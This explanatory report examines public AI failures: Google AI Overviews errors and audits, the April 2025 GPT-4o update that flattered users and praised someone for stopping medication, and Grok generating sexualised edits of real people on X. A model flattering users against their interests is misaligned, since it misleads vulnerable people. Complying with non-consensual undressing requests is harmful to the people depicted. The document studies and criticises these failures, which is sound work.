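The failure was frequent on those words. Wccftech's *Searching For The Term “disregard” Breaks Google Search, See For Yourself* reports that four searches for "disregard" returned four differently worded replies, none of which was a definition. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports one correct result and one wrong one in private browsing.

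Google could have found this bug before the public did. Dictionary words form a finite list, so a program could have submitted all of them and flagged every reply that began with "Understood" or "Message ignored". No such list exists for questions like the one about rocks. Searches for definitions of common English words had also worked for years, so repeating old searches after the update would have exposed the problem.

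The consequences were mild, which may partly explain the lack of checking. Someone who couldn't get a definition of "ignore" had to scroll down the page. Reid said in the interview that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before launch. But AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by then, so even a trivial fault could annoy many people. News coverage also appeared in the results again, and Engadget noted that some people who searched for the affected words saw a block of articles about the bug above the dictionary links.

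Reid said Google fixed the bug, but similar behaviour continued with phrases. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that in mid-June a Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply so friendly that it seemed like flirting. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that by October AI Overviews often appeared for apparent typos and for searches that matched no web pages. One such reply suggested that the user's message might have been "random keyboard input". That suggestion was probably right, but Google had decided in 2024 not to show AI Overviews for this sort of query.

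## The AI Overviews errors that do not go viral

Anyone can tell that an AI Overview is wrong when it says to put glue on pizza, but most errors in AI Overviews are harder to spot. One said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Hardly anyone would post a screenshot of that, so to learn how common such errors are, someone has to check the answers to a large set of queries.

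### The Oumi analysis

The Marley error comes from an analysis that The New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published in April 2026. The Miami Herald reprinted the Times article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

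The queries came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and downloaded the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then checked the Overview against SimpleQA's answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

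The newspaper reported that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second.

Those two percentages are based on less data than the full 4,326 searches. Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the February answers, partly because it excluded those whose cited passages it could not find. The 37% and 56% match a smaller comparison of 158 questions, where Webb reports them as shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Still, a rise of 19 points is too large to attribute to chance even with 158 questions, and in the larger February sample, 57% of correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

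Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Digital Today, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked selection of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other, so faults in the answer key probably explain only part of the 9% that Oumi counted as wrong.

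Adriance's point about what people search for is stronger. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). The 9% error rate therefore applies to hard trivia, and the rate on everyday queries is probably lower.

Oumi graded only the answer to the question and ignored errors in the rest of the text. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an AI Overview that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. Oumi counted that answer as correct if the question was about his age.

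Critics also asked how one AI can grade another. Webb says that people checked a sample of the judgements, including those on 25 accurate AI Overviews, and found very few mistakes. The sample was small. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) later compared the public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67% of the statements supported, and HallOumi 54%. Oumi used a newer version, which may be better, but Oumi's count of unsupported claims could well be too high.

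### How many wrong answers an hour?

The most repeated claim from the analysis was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 10% of that is about 57 million. The calculation wrongly assumes that every search shows an AI Overview and that every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

The 57 million figure comes from multiplying the number of searches (N), the share that show an AI Overview (c) and the error rate (p), with c set to 100%. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, the result when c is 50% and p is 9%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found an AI Overview on only 13.7% of the queries they tried.

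| Searches with an AI Overview (c) | AI Overviews that are wrong (p) | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |

The 2% in the last row is invented to allow for everyday queries being easier than SimpleQA. The 13.7% doesn't come from a random sample of Google's traffic, so none of these rows is a good estimate, and outsiders don't have the data to make one. Even the last row implies nearly 40 million wrong answers a day, and the public hears about almost none of them. Google's figure of one in 7 million doesn't contradict these totals, because it counts only policy violations.

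### An audit of 55,393 searches

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they collected 55,393 queries in 19 categories, and a program typed each one into Google from a fresh browser in Virginia.

AI Overviews appeared on 7,583 of the queries, or 13.7%. Questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The rate was 26.6% for health queries and 7.5% for politics. Just over half of the queries were about sports, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often AI Overviews appear on other kinds of queries, such as requests for medical advice.

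One AI Overview can contain true and false claims side by side. The researchers therefore had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each one into single facts, about 13 on average and 98,020 in total. The model then compared each fact with the text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% |
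| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of claims. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two, both of which rated the claim too favorably. The step that split the text into facts missed about one fact in six.

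A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not read cited pages on social media, including YouTube and Reddit. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the program read them, which is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. The real share of unsupported claims is therefore probably between 5% and 11%.

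Only 42% of the AI Overviews studied by Xu and colleagues had support for every claim. More than half of those in Oumi's February sample also contained at least one unsupported claim. A much larger share of claims was unsupported in Oumi's sample (33%, compared with 11% for Xu and colleagues), but its AI Overviews averaged only three claims each, so each had fewer chances to include an unsupported one.

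### Unsupported does not mean false

A claim can be true even if none of the cited pages mentions it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an AI Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the website AXS. No cited page mentioned AXS, so the citations were faulty, but the claim may still have been true. Claims that a cited page contradicts are more likely to be false. For example, one AI Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although the cited pages described a flyby.

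A claim can be false even when a source supports it, as with the advice to eat rocks. Among the AI Overviews in Oumi's sample that gave wrong answers, the cited passages supported about half of the claims, though some of those claims were presumably true details surrounding the error.

The share of unsupported claims therefore measures how often a reader who followed the links would fail to find confirmation, not how often the claims are wrong. Agnoli and colleagues cite research that found people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources.

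Agnoli and colleagues ran an audit of their own in September 2026, on health questions, and got the worst result of the three:

| Queries | What the grader compared claims with | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA trivia, February | Cited passages only | 33% |
| Trending searches, March and April | Full text of cited pages | 11% |
| Health questions, September | Cited pages | about 43% |

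Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Oumi counted a fact as unsupported if it appeared on the cited page but outside the linked passage. The health audit counted only statements that carried a link, and its questions were long and specific. The audit's 43% figure includes a correction for HallOumi's strictness, but the correction is rough, and the plausible range is 31% to 55%.

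### Wrong answers about health

In January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation into AI Overviews about health. The newspaper showed answers to experts, who called one about liver tests "dangerous" and "alarming" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions a serious error about pancreatic cancer.

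The liver answer gave ranges of normal test results but left out that they depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). A seriously ill person could have compared their results with these ranges and concluded that they were healthy. Patients would struggle to notice this error because it is mostly an omission.

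Google removed the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days after The Guardian's report, Gizmodo confirmed that both were gone. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of the questions could still produce an Overview. Google would not comment on individual removals.

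Blocking exact phrases works fairly well for a question like the one about rocks, which most people copied from a screenshot, but badly for questions about liver tests, because patients will phrase the same question in dozens of ways.

Agnoli and colleagues examined health answers on a much larger scale. They searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer should include and, for many questions, particular claims it should avoid. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, far more than for the trending health searches, probably because the HealthBench questions were longer, averaging 44 words.

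GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving things out. In emergencies, 95% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency. But for 2,065 of the answered questions, physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions made at least one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

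The 22.2% covers only questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake, so it is not the share of all health answers that are harmful. HealthBench questions are also longer than typical searches, although the main findings held when the researchers kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

AI Overviews with well-supported claims were no more accurate than the others. This may be because the model first writes an answer from what it learned in training and the system then looks for matching pages, though the researchers could not test this. The same process might explain why, in Oumi's analysis, the upgrade to Gemini 3 improved accuracy while support got worse. If this explanation is right, giving AI Overviews better sources would improve their accuracy less than one would hope.

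### Businesses that were not closing

In July 2026, customers of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, began asking whether it was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that this confused her because nobody had ever discussed closing. On 18 July, she received a screenshot of an AI Overview that said the bakery would close permanently on 31 July. She spent the following days correcting the error "one phone call and one walk-in customer at a time" (PPC Land, 2026). The AI Overview had apparently mixed up her bakery with another Anna Mae's, in Illinois, that was closing.

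Herrfort found no formal way to report the error, according to Relevant Audience, which relays a CBC News story. She typed a correction into Google's AI search bar and hoped somebody would read it. Google told CBC that the vast majority of AI Overviews meet its standards for accuracy. That may well be true, but it did little to help her.

The Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, had a similar problem for longer. Its co-owner, Chanel Bush, told News 5 Cleveland that sales had been dropping for weeks before a customer mentioned that an AI Overview listed the shop as permanently closed and gave the wrong address. Nobody has shown that the error caused the drop. Such an error could last because people who believe a shop has closed don't go there, and so never mention it to the owner.

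### The Munich ruling

Two publishers in Munich took Google to court over an error of the same kind. In January 2026 they searched for their online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes) and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It then described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services, sent after phone calls that had never taken place. It had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies.

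According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google replied to their complaint on 2 February that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. In between, a new search produced much the same text.

On 28 May the Regional Court of Munich I granted most of a request for an interim injunction against Google, which the press reported in June. Google may not repeat the claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability unusual.

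Under earlier German case law, a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it helps people find what others have written. The Munich court held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, which it treated as Google's own statements. The AI had summarised and judged the results in its own words. Above all, its answers included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publishers could not have sued the pages' owners over them. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers.

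Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law, under which a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article corrects it. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This is a good reply because Google promotes the feature as a way to save people work.

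The court also found that Google could have checked the text by comparing it with the cited pages. This seems technically feasible, because Xu and colleagues automated that comparison for 98,020 claims. They found that 7% of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages their program could read. Very few of those would defame anyone, but finding the ones that do takes much less work than checking every claim against the whole web.

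Google told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that AI Overviews are designed to reflect information on the web. That describes the rocks answer well, but not the answer in the German case. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported on it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

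### Why users miss them

Someone who already knew the truth found each of these errors. Oumi had an answer key, and Herrfort knew her own plans. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. He knew this was wrong because he had just seen a news story about the death, and a Daily Mail headline below the AI Overview mentioned it too.

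Most people search for things they don't know, so they often don't recognise a wrong answer. Common sense was enough to reject the glue and rocks answers, but an ordinary error looks like a correct answer. When Oumi asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the AI Overview gave the Neuse, although the tourism website it had found pointed to the Little River. A local might have noticed the error, but would have had little reason to post about it.

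## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and it began to flatter users. It praised terrible business ideas and congratulated people who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication. Users noticed the change almost at once, though they rarely notice a wrong date in an AI Overview. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or approve of their actions when an honest answer would be less welcome.

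### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback while users posted screenshots on X and Reddit. On Sunday 27 April, Altman conceded that recent changes had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it could do without retraining the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Everyone had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls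 back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users at the time as about 500 million.

The rollback did not remove the flattery entirely. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had complained about more than one update, so he probably meant GG too. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

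### The examples people shared

One user told ChatGPT that they had diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had made a clear choice and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing," according to CNN (2025). Another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on that case.

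Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a Reddit post about a plan to sell "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT called "genius". According to the post's title, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000. The post included the prompt, so other people could try it themselves.

The press relied on users' posts for all three examples, but they are plausible because OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

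Some of the worst answers came from people testing the model. The toaster story was obviously invented. Another message, apparently also invented, said the user had stopped taking medication and left their family, who had sent radio signals through the walls. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as an example prompt from an account that often criticises AI. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The test was still fair, because a person with real delusions might send a similar message.

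### How approval got into the training

After a language model learns to predict text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, software scores the answers using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

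A simple model shows how harmless-looking changes can do this. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, T its score for user approval and w the weight on approval:

total reward = P + wT.

Suppose two changes each add 0.3 to w. With invented scores for a candid answer and a flattering one, the totals are:

| Answer | P | T | Total with one change (w = 0.3) | Total with both (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
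| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one only when both changes are combined, so engineers who test each change alone won't see the problem. Training on the combined scores then makes flattery more likely across many kinds of prompt.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the thumbs signal was probably too easy to exploit. He quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. With thumbs buttons, the user does both. A separate rater would have had no stake in hearing that the "shit on a stick" plan was brilliant.

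The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison suspected the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed removing it. Training was probably the larger cause, since OpenAI still rolled back the whole update after changing the prompt.

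### What each test showed

OpenAI had run its usual tests on the update. These included *offline evaluations*, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts and graders score the results, and an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
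| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Positive |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | No result |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily.

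Accounts of the spot checks differ. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but then at least some staff understood the fault better than OpenAI's post suggests.

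OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Lambert is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that a company in this position has hundreds of signals to check, and points out that researchers are used to trusting measurements over a vague feeling. He also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right."

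The lack of a sycophancy evaluation in OpenAI's launch checks is harder to excuse. The company's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) came with public code and data. In one of the paper's tests, a model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or some mathematics twice, the second time with a note about the user's opinion of the work. The work is the same both times, so if the model praises it more when the user likes it, the model is responding to the user's opinion and not the work. OpenAI was working on similar evaluations when it released the update, but had not yet added them to its launch checks.

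### Why an A/B test of approval could not find the fault

An A/B test compares averages. Suppose a new version is less useful, which lowers its average rating by 0.3 points out of ten, and more flattering, which raises it by 0.5. The test shows an improvement:

−0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2.

Adding users to the test doesn't help. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a test with 1,000 users in each group measures the difference in average ratings to within about 0.18 points, and one with 100,000 in each group measures it to within about 0.02. The larger test only makes the company more confident in releasing the worse model. More users do help with tail failures, because a large enough test will eventually include them.

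In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people favor flattering AI models. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received advice about a personal conflict from either a flattering model or a more candid one. They rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. In the experiment where participants discussed a real conflict of their own, those who received flattering answers rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would record the preference for flattery but not its effect on the relationship.

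More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make several versions of one OpenAI model. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. Participants who discussed policy questions or emails with these assistants found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the most flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was 51 percentage points more accurate. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small difference in ratings could have gone unnoticed.

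One possible reason the public hated an update that users in A/B tests had liked is that people rate answers one at a time. Praise like "brilliant question" may be pleasant at first but irritating by the thirtieth time, and OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Screenshots also let people compare answers, and someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius may half believe it until they see that it says the same to other people.

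The people who posted may also have differed from the average user. Altman wrote that there were "some very good parts" of the recent updates, and Lambert wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. The A/B test may have measured approval quite accurately, but OpenAI mistakenly treated approval as evidence that the model was good.

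A company that uses A/B tests to shape a chatbot's personality can also have graders score a random sample of its answers for flattery, whether or not users enjoyed them. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, therefore went too far when he called sycophancy the "inevitable result" of shaping chatbots this way.

### When extremes are evidence of a general shift

The extreme examples from the April update reflected a change in ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour. By contrast, there was never a strong case that answers recommending glue on pizza or eating rocks were typical of AI Overviews.

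A moderate shift in a model's typical behaviour can cause a large increase in extreme answers, so users may notice the extremes first. For example, suppose that flattery scores for answers follow a bell curve, and that an answer is outrageous enough to post if it scores at least four standard deviations above the average. About one answer in 31,600 reaches that threshold. If an update raises the average by one standard deviation, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above the new average, and about one answer in 741 reaches it, making outrageous answers about 43 times as common. The typical answer changes less dramatically, though it is now more flattering than 84% of the old ones. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, but many other distributions show the same effect.

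A single extreme answer is still weak evidence of such a shift, because with 500 million weekly users, someone will get even a one-in-a-million answer. The evidence is stronger if other people can reproduce the answer, but it isn't conclusive, since reporters could reproduce the rocks answer too.

A viral example is a sign of a common fault when milder versions also appear in answers to ordinary requests. CTV News describes a user who asked ChatGPT a list of questions about the Beatles and Wings that were not designed to provoke flattery. When the user complained about being praised for them, ChatGPT replied that the questions "really are that incredible" and compared the user to "serious thinkers, good philosophers, and real historians".

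People can post ordinary examples selectively too, so the best check is to ask a few questions of one's own. If lavish praise appears in half of all answers, five ordinary questions have a 97% chance of producing some:

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

If it appears in one answer in 1,000, the chance is only 0.5%. This check would have been useless for finding the rocks answer, but it works well for a fault that affects everyday use. OpenAI therefore did not need a huge test set to find the flattery. Its existing evaluations almost certainly contained flattering answers, and graders could have found them if asked to look.

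Timing is another clue, because an update is a likely cause when many people who don't know each other report the same change just after it. CTV News found a late-March complaint about ChatGPT's chummy new tone, which fits Altman's remark about more than one update. But people's memories of dates are unreliable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who remembered the April version as objective and thought the flattery began after May.

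### What OpenAI promised and later reported

In its posts of 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to spot checks by expert testers;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and improve its offline and A/B tests;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
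- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest follow-up was OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training the new models. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

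The A/B figures are more useful because they come from real conversations and measure the fault instead of users' opinion of it. But they show only relative change, so a 69% fall could take sycophancy from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The offline scores may also look too good if the evaluation used a grader similar to the one in training, because the models would have learned to score well with that grader.

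In October 2025 OpenAI added new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, which its launch process had not covered in April. It later began replaying real conversations through unreleased models to see how they would respond. Less is known about its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. That promise matters most if testers again dislike a model that users enjoy.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, many users complained that it was cold and had forgotten their rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI first restored GPT-4o for paying users, then in October announced a version with a personality more like GPT-4o's. Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that some people still complained about flattery, while others, including some who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirming answers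 for emotional support.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen to the second group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In April, HH had done well on several measures, including whether users came back daily.

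## Grok's sexualised image edits, January 2026

The public saw ChatGPT's flattery only when users posted screenshots of their private chats. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, growing numbers of X users asked it to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, and within days people were making huge numbers of these requests.

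### How the requests spread

Anyone on X can mention @Grok in a reply to a post, and the chatbot's answer appears in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, traces the problem to 2025, when xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August and requests to undress people on X increased throughout December. According to Holyrood, X launched its image-editing feature on 29 December.

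On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

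Most users were editing other people's pictures. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them under another person's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 asked for an image. In some of the worst cases, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and strangers then asked Grok for sexualised or degrading versions.

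### How many images Grok made

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million, that share gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

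| Count | Images made | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | none given |

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a Google model on 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand.

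The CCDH sampled 20,000 images, so chance alone would move its 65% figure by less than one percentage point. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance alone, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH's figure of 3 million sexualised images depends much more on its definition of "sexualised" than on chance. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably be included. The Independent reported that the CCDH did not examine the users' prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. The figure is also not a count of victims, because some people appear in many pictures and some pictures may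 show nobody real.

Even so, all three counts found that sexualised or scantily dressed people made up a very large share of Grok's output, despite using different samples and definitions. The lowest estimate comes to about 200,000 images a day.

### Why publicity made the failure common

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how Grok made it easier to create and spread fake sexual images of people. Previously, a person had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already there, and a single reply to it was enough to have Grok generate the image and post it publicly.

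Grok's picture appeared below the request for it, so anyone who saw the picture also saw the words to copy. Everyone who saw the pictures on X was already on the site where they could ask for more, whereas people who see a screenshot of a strange AI Overview may never open Google to try the search.

There is direct evidence that users imitated one another. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The Guardian reported that users in these posts coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to Grok's pictures.

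It is unclear how much of the 14-fold rise came from imitation. The new editing feature had been available for only two of the nine days before Musk's posts, so part of the rise would probably have happened anyway as people discovered it. Musk also has a vast audience. Nobody seems to have separated these effects from the effect of ordinary users copying each other.

Grok had already failed in public in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic replies on X. Other users could read the replies immediately, without waiting for anyone to share a screenshot.

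### Requests that double every day

A small example shows what imitation does to an error rate. Suppose an image chatbot receives 100,000 ordinary requests a day, none of which causes trouble. On the first day (day 0), ten more requests ask it to undress somebody, and it complies with 90% of them. Other users copy the idea, so the number of such requests doubles daily. If U is the number of these requests, the error rate is

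0.9U / (100,000 + U).

| Day | Requests to undress someone | Harmful pictures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,152 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 9,216 | 8.4% |
| 14 | 163,840 | 147,456 | 56% |

The chatbot is the same on day 14 as on day 0, and only the mix of requests has changed. A random sample of 1,000 requests from day 0 would have had about a 9% chance of including at least one harmful picture, so the company might reasonably have reported an error rate close to zero. By day 14, that figure would be useless for estimating how often the chatbot produced harmful pictures.

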